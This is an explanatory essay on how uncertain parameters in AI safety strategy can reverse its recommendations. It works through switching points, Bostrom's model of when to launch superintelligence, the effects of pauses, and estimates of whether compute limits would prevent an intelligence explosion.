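# AI safety strategies that depend on unresolved empirical questions

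## How one uncertain quantity can reverse a recommendation

AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, increasingly includes advice on strategy, such as whether companies should slow down, whether they should publish their most capable models, and how rival states should treat one another. Much of this advice looks ahead to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) and to alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). Advisers have to assume numbers for things they cannot yet measure. Two advisers who share the same values and reason correctly can still recommend opposite courses because they assumed different numbers.

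Here, a parameter is a quantity in an argument that has a true value nobody yet knows, such as the yearly rate at which safety work lowers risk. A small invented example shows how much a recommendation can depend on one parameter.

### Two options and one unknown

Suppose a government must choose between letting superintelligence development continue at full speed ("Proceed") and holding it back for some years of safety work ("Delay"). Alignment will turn out to be either easy or hard. The table gives the benefit of each of the four possible outcomes in arbitrary units. The numbers are not estimates and were invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

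| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 70 | 50 |

Proceeding is best if alignment is easy, because the benefits come early and nothing goes wrong, but it loses everything if alignment is hard. Delay yields 30 units less than proceeding if alignment is easy, because the wait was unnecessary, and 50 units more if alignment is hard.

Let p be the probability that alignment is hard. Weighting each outcome by its probability, Proceed is worth 100(1 − p) on average. Delay is worth 70(1 − p) + 50p, which simplifies to 70 − 20p. The two are equal when

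100(1 − p) = 70 − 20p, so 30 = 80p, and p = 0.375.

The better choice changes from Proceed to Delay when the parameter rises above 0.375. A parameter value at which the best action changes is called a switching point.

Two advisers can accept the same table and still give opposite advice because they estimate p differently. The first puts p at 0.30, which makes Proceed worth 70 and Delay 64, so she recommends Proceed. The second puts it at 0.45, which makes Proceed worth 55 and Delay 61, so he recommends Delay. Each may well suspect the other of recklessness or timidity, though they disagree only about the value of p.

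British officials do this kind of calculation routinely. HM Treasury, in *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, calls the result a "switching value" and tells analysts to work one out at least for their preferred option. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an imaginary project, Option Willow, with an initial investment of £2,000,000. In present-value terms, its benefits are £3,540,000 and its other costs are £958,000. The difference, £2,582,000, is the initial investment at which Willow would just break even. The official deciding on Willow therefore only needs to know whether the initial investment is likely to overrun by more than 29 percent.

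### Which disagreements matter

Someone who puts p at 0.50 and someone who puts it at 0.95 disagree about p much more than the two advisers above, yet both choose Delay, the first by 60 to 50 and the second by 51 to 5. They would still differ over how much to sacrifice for a delay.

Two groups of writers on the future of AI have a real dispute of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change, like the change electricity brought. Members of both camps nonetheless agreed on a list of policies in a joint 2025 essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, whistleblowers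 to have stronger protection, and governments to have enough expertise to follow the industry. For each of these measures, both forecasts fall on the side of the switching point that favors adopting it.

For other measures, the recommendation depends on how the same dispute is resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions, justified by the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, would make matters much worse if AI is a normal technology. How much a disagreement about the future matters therefore depends on the decision at hand.

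A planner can therefore also ignore a parameter that never crosses its switching point, however uncertain it is. For example, forecasting Willow's equipment costs more accurately would be wasted effort. If those costs run 40 percent over forecast every year, the project still produces a net benefit of £432,000, and they would have to reach roughly two and a half times the forecast before the project stopped being worthwhile.

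Even when a problem has many uncertain parameters, only a few may determine the recommendation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a RAND analysis of the federal guarantee that the United States gave to terrorism insurers after the attacks of September 2001. Congress had to decide in 2007 whether to renew the guarantee, and wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money or saved it. RAND ran a computer model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain parameters. The likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover did the most to distinguish the cases in which the guarantee saved money. The Congressional Budget Office and the US Treasury had both found that the guarantee cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that this share would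 be zero. Almost any other figure would have reversed their conclusion.

One parameter's switching point depends on the values of the others. Suppose the payoff to Delay when alignment is easy, listed as 70 in the table, is uncertain. For someone who puts p at 0.6, Delay is the better choice as long as that payoff is above 25, so there is little reason to argue about the estimate. For someone who puts p at 0.4, the payoff has to be above 66.7, so a small downward correction would change the recommendation.

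### Facts and values

Whether alignment is hard is an empirical question that research could in principle answer, and p only expresses how unsure people are until then. Other numbers in such arguments are value parameters, which describe how much a person cares about one outcome compared with another. A discount rate, for example, is how much someone marks down a benefit for arriving later. Risk aversion is how strongly a person prefers a safe result to a gamble with the same average.

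Values can reverse a recommendation just as facts can. An impatient adviser might multiply both of Delay's payoffs by 0.9 because the benefits come late, which raises the switching point from 0.375 to about 0.45. If this adviser and a patient colleague agree that p is 0.4, the colleague prefers Delay by 62 to 60, while the impatient adviser prefers Proceed by 60 to 55.8. Risk aversion lowers the switching point. An adviser who values each outcome at the square root of its payoff, so that the step from 0 to 50 matters far more than the step from 50 to 100, should switch to Delay once p passes roughly 0.19.

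In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) presents a model in which both kinds of parameter can reverse the recommendation. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries some yearly risk of ending humanity. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile if the extra growth outweighs the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones estimates that value at about six times a person's yearly consumption in the United States today. The break-even risk is therefore 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

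Jones compares two annual risks of extinction from AI, using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 (each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being). At 1 percent, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which increases consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 percent, the best policy is to shut the AI down immediately. A difference in risk well within the range of reasonable opinion can therefore reverse the recommendation, though Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and the result doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is.

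Jones then holds the risk at 1 percent and changes only the level of risk aversion. Raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the recommended time to run the AI from 40 years to four and a half, because large gains in consumption now add much less to well-being. But risk aversion doesn't affect whether to run the AI at all. Jones adjusts the model so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption at every level of risk aversion, which keeps the break-even point the same. At a 2 percent risk, the best choice is not to run the AI, whether the coefficient is 1, 2 or 3.

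The line between empirical inputs and value judgments is not always clear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another growth model with a risk of extinction, uses risk-aversion coefficients of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range that covers the usual empirical estimates. Economists can measure how people respond to risk in ordinary economic life, but no measurement can settle whether a society should gamble with its survival on the basis of those preferences. Some models need both kinds of input. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), for example, combines the pace of safety progress with discounting and extra weight for the worse off.

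Robert and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Methodology of Positive Policy Analysis*, divide policy disputes into disagreements about how the world works and disagreements about values. The first group covers what to include in the analysis, which model to use and what numbers to put into it. The second covers who counts, what counts and how much, including the choice of discount rate. Further investigation can narrow disagreements of fact, but disagreements of value call for compromise. Robert and Zeckhauser add that advocates often present a difference in values as a difference over data, because it is hard to talk people out of their values. An adviser who insists that alignment is easy may in fact be unwilling to wait for the benefits, in which case no experiment on alignment will change the advice.

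### When nobody can agree on the probability

The derivation above assumed that somebody could put a number on p. Often nobody can offer one that the other people involved will accept. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Lempert and colleagues use a narrower definition that leaves out how to value the outcomes. The wider definition suits AI better because people disagree about p, about whether "easy" and "hard" are a sensible way to divide up the future, and about how bad it would be to lose the early benefits of AI.

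A switching point is still useful here because the parties only have to agree on whether p is above or below 0.375, not on its exact value. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what one would have to believe to reject one option for another. If that doesn't settle the choice, planners can look for a robust policy, which does acceptably in most futures, or one with little regret, which never does much worse than the best action for the future that occurs. They can also put off the choice and spend resources on learning more first.

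### Four parameters behind the main disputes

**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability in research to far beyond it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's definition of the period to be modeled, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If that takes decades, governments can write rules as problems appear. If it takes months, any safeguard that is not ready beforehand will probably come too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* names this as the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to hold it back.

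**The offense-defense balance** compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. An AI that finds software flaws helps both intruders who exploit them and owners who repair them, so the recommendation depends on who gains more. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and no one can recall them. If attackers gain more, there is a case for keeping such models out of circulation. If defenders gain more, restricting the models hurts defenders more than attackers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls the restrictive approach nonproliferation and the alternative resilience. It favors resilience, which spreads defenses across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint.

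**Alignment difficulty** is how much work it takes to make very capable systems pursue their developers' aims. The payoff table allows only "easy" and "hard", but difficulty varies by degree. Gan approaches it through the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of research provides. If the research is productive, a short delay adds a lot of safety. If it is weak, keeping danger under the same limit can take years. Greater difficulty does not always favor waiting, though. Delay's payoff of 50 in the hard world depends on researchers using the extra time well. If extra work barely helps and that payoff drops to 10, the switching point rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

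**Physical limits** are the limits that energy, heat, materials and the laws of nature place on computation, and therefore on AI. Strategy depends on how far these limits are above present technology. If they are close, hardware progress will slow on its own, and more computing power will require more chips and electricity, which inspectors can track. If they are distant, each generation of chips can do much more than the last, and a treaty that caps the number of chips will allow more computing power every year.

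## How long to delay superintelligence

The payoff table above lists Delay as a single option without specifying its length. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, asks how long a delay should last. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Surgeons may become more skilled if the patient waits, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse aging, so people it could have saved may die during a delay.

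The paper makes two simplifications. It counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. It also treats the launch as a single event that either kills everyone or succeeds.

### Now or never

Suppose first that the only choice is between launching today and never launching. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀ to the average person. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

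x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy today at 40 years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With no change in the quality of life, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. If aging proves harder to defeat and life expectancy reaches only 60 years, the limit drops to 33.3 percent. For someone who puts the risk at 50 percent, whether launching raises life expectancy therefore depends on how far superintelligence can extend life, which is a question about biology rather than AI safety.

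### The risk at which to launch

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. Let p be the risk today, and let λ be the continuous rate at which the risk falls (10 percent a year corresponds to λ ≈ 0.105). If we leave out quality of life for now, a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years to each person.

Waiting a little longer has two benefits. People live through the waiting time itself, which is worth one year per year of waiting, and the risk falls, which is worth λp/m₁. The cost is that some people die before a launch that they might have survived, which comes to m₀(1 − p)/m₁. Benefit and cost are equal when

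1 + λp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

The best time to launch is now unless the starting risk is above this level. With progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 18.6 percent. The best wait is then 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. The table gives the threshold and the best wait for other rates of progress.

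| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
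| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The best wait is short when progress in reducing the risk is either very slow or very fast. If the starting risk is 50 percent and researchers cut it by only 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers it by half a percentage point. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait loses more lives than it saves. If researchers instead cut the risk by 90 percent a year, it falls to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, so more waiting soon gains little. By the formula, waiting becomes worthwhile once progress exceeds about 2.3 percent a year. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is between 7 and 8 percent a year, and gets shorter as progress speeds up beyond that.

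Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk. Gan derives a rate of 8.3 percent a month, or about 64 percent a year, from the AI Futures Project's judgments about how much a year of safety work would help. The estimates Gan cites for the starting risk vary widely, from 75 percent by the AI Futures Project and 25 percent by the forecasting group Samotsvety to medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These figures refer to somewhat different events and periods, so they fit the formula only roughly.

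Even so, they show that the rate of progress matters more than the starting risk. If progress is 10 percent a year, someone who accepts the surveys' estimate of the starting risk should launch at once, someone who accepts Samotsvety's should wait 2.8 years, and someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's should wait 13 years. If progress is 64 percent a year, all of them should wait between nine months and 3.4 years, so most of the practical disagreement about the starting risk would disappear.

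### Impatience, quality of life and caution

The thresholds so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year of life now. Adding a discount rate ρ changes the threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + λ), which can reverse the advice. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, the advice without discounting is to launch immediately, because the risk is below the 97.1 percent threshold. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the threshold falls to 44 percent. The risk is then above the threshold and will never come down, so the advice is never to launch. The advice switches at a discount rate of about 2.4 percent.

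Discounting has this effect because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add by far more than it reduces the value of the remaining decades that a failed one would destroy. But Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate rises to 72 percent, and the advice for a 50 percent risk is again to launch immediately.

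An impatient person may even prefer an earlier launch, because waiting delays the better life that would follow. Suppose life after the launch is ten times as good, the starting risk is 50 percent, and progress is 10 percent a year. The best wait is then 9.1 years without discounting and 4.1 years with a 3 percent discount rate.

People of different ages should also want different launch dates. With progress of 10 percent a year and no discounting, the formula gives a threshold of 48 percent for someone with ten years left to live and 13 percent for someone with sixty. At a risk of 20 percent, the older person should want to launch today and the younger one to wait four years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would make the best date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

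Risk aversion matters less in Bostrom's analysis than in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, where a higher coefficient sharply cut the recommended time to run the AI. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value extra years of life. This coefficient lengthens the wait only from 6.7 to 8.4 years, assuming a 50 percent risk, 10 percent progress, a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch.

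In Jones's model, the main benefit of AI is higher income, while in Bostrom's it is longer life. Bostrom notes that when Jones also lets AI reduce death rates, the total risk worth accepting rises greatly. Jones also assumes that AI carries the same risk every year it runs, so delaying it would not make it safer.

The weak effect of risk aversion in Bostrom's model depends on the mild coefficient. With a coefficient of 1 or more, the same utility formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be low enough to justify launching today.

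### Pausing before or after the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the finished system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time until the system is ready and a deliberate pause before launch.

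In one version, the system is ready today. Researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years, and the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five. The best pause always ends at a point where the rate of progress drops, which is after 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

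Suppose the system is five years away and researchers reduce the risk by 5 percent a year until then. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice is to develop the system quickly and then slow down before fully deploying it.

This advice assumes that the danger comes only at launch. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can happen at any time during development, because a laboratory is always running its current AI model and training stronger ones. Gan considers 18 months of development, which carry a 75 percent risk at full speed. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk to 15 percent. No later pause lowers the risk further, even if improved AI models make safety research three times as productive.

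A later pause is clearly better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn from early models is useless for later ones. The best time to start is then a little over nine months in, but the advantage is small, with a final risk of 27 percent instead of 30. After about month 17, pausing adds to the risk, because a dangerous model is already running and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Whether to hurry toward the finished system therefore depends on whether a system can cause a catastrophe before anyone launches it.

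The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Bostrom reruns the version in which the system is ready today, with a starting risk of 80 percent. If medicine brought the death rate down to its post-launch level without superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18, or to almost 34 at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If near-superintelligent systems doubled the death rate, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would shrink to 2.6 years. One reader objected online that the paper gives no estimate of how likely the medical breakthrough is, although it would change the conclusion so much. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but said that progress had been slow so far.

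### Letting tests decide

A fixed pause takes no account of what researchers learn during the pause. In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know the starting risk and treats seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Researchers run a safety test each time they have reduced the risk by another 20 percent. The probability that a system fails the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 30 percent risk fails three times in ten. After each result, the decision-maker updates the probabilities of the seven values and chooses again whether to launch or wait.

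The solution is a policy of launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after repeated failures. If the system is ready today and progress follows the rates given above, the expected wait is 1.4 years for a true starting risk of 1 percent and 8.9 years for a risk of 99 percent.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In this version, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress during the five-year stage is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The decision-maker is better off in both cases, by about 3 to 4 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

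### Who counts

The person-affecting view is the assumption that most favors an early launch. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites, uses almost the same mathematics as Bostrom's model but aims to maximize the chance that humanity survives. The background risk that matters is then the yearly probability of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, rather than the rate at which individuals die.

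If that probability is 0.1 percent a year and safety progress is 10 percent, the threshold for launching falls from 18.6 percent to about 0.9 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait is then 29 years instead of eight months. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore differ by almost three decades on how long to wait, depending on whether they count individual deaths or only extinction.

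Binder also points out that a new safety technique could make humanity less safe. A government that puts its own risk of destruction in a war at 1 percent a year would launch a superintelligence once the AI risk fell to about 9 percent. A technique that lowered the risk from 15 to 5 percent could therefore persuade that government to launch while the risk was still far too high for everyone else.

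Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from eight months, the selfish optimum, to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6 percent to about 6. Because life expectancy changes little near the selfish optimum, people now alive would give up rather little for a much safer launch.

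Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He treats it as one of the theories in a "moral parliament", a way of weighing several ethical theories against each other, and thinks it is worth finding out what each theory implies we should do. He also argues that governments in practice do much more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. His critics answer that caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to whether humanity has one.

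The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom considers agreement by a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for taking such a risk. Bostrom states in the paper that the analysis supports no particular policy, and he argues in the online discussion that one can study the consequences of a choice separately from who should make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but Haggstrom's condition stands, because a launch that raises everyone's life expectancy would still impose a gamble on people who had refused it.

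Another objection draws on a footnote in the paper, which says that the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the now-or-never rule treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

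Bostrom replies that the simple rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later models include more factors. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The critic answers that the comparison also applies to the later models, using whatever risk remains at the time of the recommended launch. The distinction between killing and allowing is also a better defense for a government that declines to intervene than for the company that launches the system.

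### Whether the launch date would ever arrive

One reader raised a puzzle about repeating the calculation. Suppose the recommended wait is three years. A year later, the people then alive have the same life expectancy as before, so the calculation should give three years again, and the launch would never happen.

The formula avoids this because it sets a target level of risk, not a length of time. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years. A year later the risk is 45 percent and the formula gives 8.4 years, so the end date stays the same. The date would keep receding only if the risk stopped falling or if decision-makers ignored the progress already made.

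The people in charge of developing superintelligence might well keep postponing it for other reasons. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but at each moment prefers to do it a little later. Even without such weakness, delay could be endless if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each generation may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant power or an international body might postpone indefinitely.

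### What a pause does to the next race

A leading developer could pause on its own for as long as it stayed ahead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. That would allow a pause of 3.6 months but not one of 1.3 years. A longer pause would require a government moratorium or an international agreement, and Bostrom fears that either could become permanent.

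A longer pause also risks a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up while developers are barred from using it to build stronger AI. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers can make a sudden leap when it ends. Bostrom argues that this could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. In the extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a dangerous model, and governments could no longer control it.

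One of Bostrom's online critics replies that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus that it was safe to continue. Such a pause would avoid the overhang but would be much harder to achieve, because inspectors would have to restrain chip design and research on algorithms as well as the training of large models.

Under Gan's model, the answer may be less demanding. Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples during a one-year pause, and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. If the laboratory went back to using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research after the pause, it would initially develop at double its earlier speed. But it could also repeat its original path at the original speed with only 12.5 percent, and use the rest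 for safety research. The overhang favors safety only if the limit on capability research stays in force after the pause, until development is complete.

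## Whether AI progress will accelerate itself

Gan's calculation of what happens after a pause assumes that research speeds up when a laboratory has more computing power. Research could also speed up because AI does more of it, so that better AI helps produce still better AI. In the extreme case, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own algorithms at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stayed the same. Whether that can happen depends largely on how well research labor can substitute for computing power.

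### What takeoff speed changes

In an early essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that technical researchers and strategists should respond differently to takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, which lasts years or decades, researchers can study something close to the system they must make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast takeoff, which lasts months, weeks or days, leaves too little time for most of these benefits. Work done today therefore matters more if takeoff is fast, so they argued that technical researchers should concentrate on that case.

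Someone choosing a broader strategy should not simply assume a fast takeoff, because the strategy may affect how likely one is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modeled on the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, which is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast anyway. But a design that is hard to understand may also be harder for the AI itself to improve. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so a strategist might prefer this design.

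The same uncertainty affects when to spend money on safety. In a slow takeoff, money spent later buys better-informed work, but in a fast one human researchers would have only months to use it. AI systems could also do some of this research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, argued in an October 2025 interview that society needs a plan to redirect AI labor toward the problems AI creates. Money for computing power could then buy a lot of safety research even at a late stage, provided that people can trust the AI doing it.

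Regulators can learn from public releases only if the released models resemble the ones that companies use internally. Suppose a company uses each new model for three months before releasing it. At the historical pace, public models are three months of progress behind. If progress became ten times faster, the same delay would equal two and a half years of progress at the historical pace. Rules written in response to public incidents would then come too late, and regulators would have to look inside the companies.

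Takeoff speed also determines how much a small lead matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI. A six-month lead normally amounts to six months of progress. If the leader's research runs ten times as fast during the six months before its rival reaches the same stage, the gap grows to five years of ordinary progress. If the leader speeds up only briefly and then stalls for lack of computing power, the rival catches up.

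### How labor and computing power combine

To find out which of these is more likely, Whitfill and Wu use a production function, the kind of formula with which economists relate output to inputs:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is the computing power available for research, L is research labor, and F combines the two into "effective research". The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ describes how hard further improvements are to find. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more work than the last, and if φ is above 1, it takes less. The constant θ only sets the scale.

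Effective research is

F(K, L) = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can manage with little computing power. If σ is below 1, adding more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

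The table shows the factor by which effective research increases as labor grows, assuming that labor and computing power have equal weights, that both start at 1, and that computing power stays at 1.

| σ | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | no ceiling |

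At σ = 2.58, a thousandfold increase in labor raises effective research about 330-fold. At σ = 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double it, and no amount of further labor would. When σ is below 1, effective research can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, a ceiling that rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a company has an AI that can fully replace its human researchers. Better algorithms let the company run more copies of this AI on the same chips, so research labor grows along with A, and more labor improves A further. Algorithms improve explosively in three cases:

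- σ is below 1, and φ > 1
- σ equals 1, and φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- σ is above 1, and φ + λ > 1

When σ is above 1, effective research eventually grows in proportion to labor, and therefore to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), so the growth rate keeps rising if φ + λ > 1. When σ equals 1, fixed computing power weakens the effect of extra labor, so λ is multiplied by 1 − γ in that condition. When σ is below 1, effective research reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

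With the invented values φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, whether an explosion occurs depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the relevant sum is 1.2 and an explosion occurs. If σ equals 1, the sum is 0.8 and no explosion occurs. If σ is below 1, φ is far too low for an explosion. People who agree on everything else about AI research can therefore expect opposite outcomes because they disagree about σ.

### One dataset, two opposite estimates

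Companies' past spending provides some evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can replace labor with computing power, the more it should respond by raising its ratio of computing power to labor, and a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change it. The elasticity is the percentage change in that ratio for each 1 percent change in the relative price.

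Whitfill and Wu collected 27 firm-years of data (a firm-year is one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In an alternative model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than raw computing power. The same data give σ = −0.10 in that model, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

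The estimates differ because the baseline model uses the price of computing power, which fell over the decade, while the alternative model uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, companies spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages. In the baseline model, they were shifting money toward an input that was getting cheaper, as we would expect if it could replace labor. In the alternative model, the input they were shifting money toward was getting more expensive, as we would expect if they could not do without it.

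The data are too weak to settle which model is right. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is the input the alternative model depends on. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

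They also point out that adding the size of training runs to the calculation drastically changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right input. That test is weaker than it looks, because their figure for research computing is just training computing divided by three, so the size of training runs predicts much of the outcome by construction.

The baseline estimate of σ is also less secure than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but calculating computing prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the switching point of 1, though only by about 1.1 standard errors (the standard error is 0.10). Using only data from 2020 onward, the baseline estimate is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Whitfill and Wu hope to run controlled experiments that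 would measure σ more directly.

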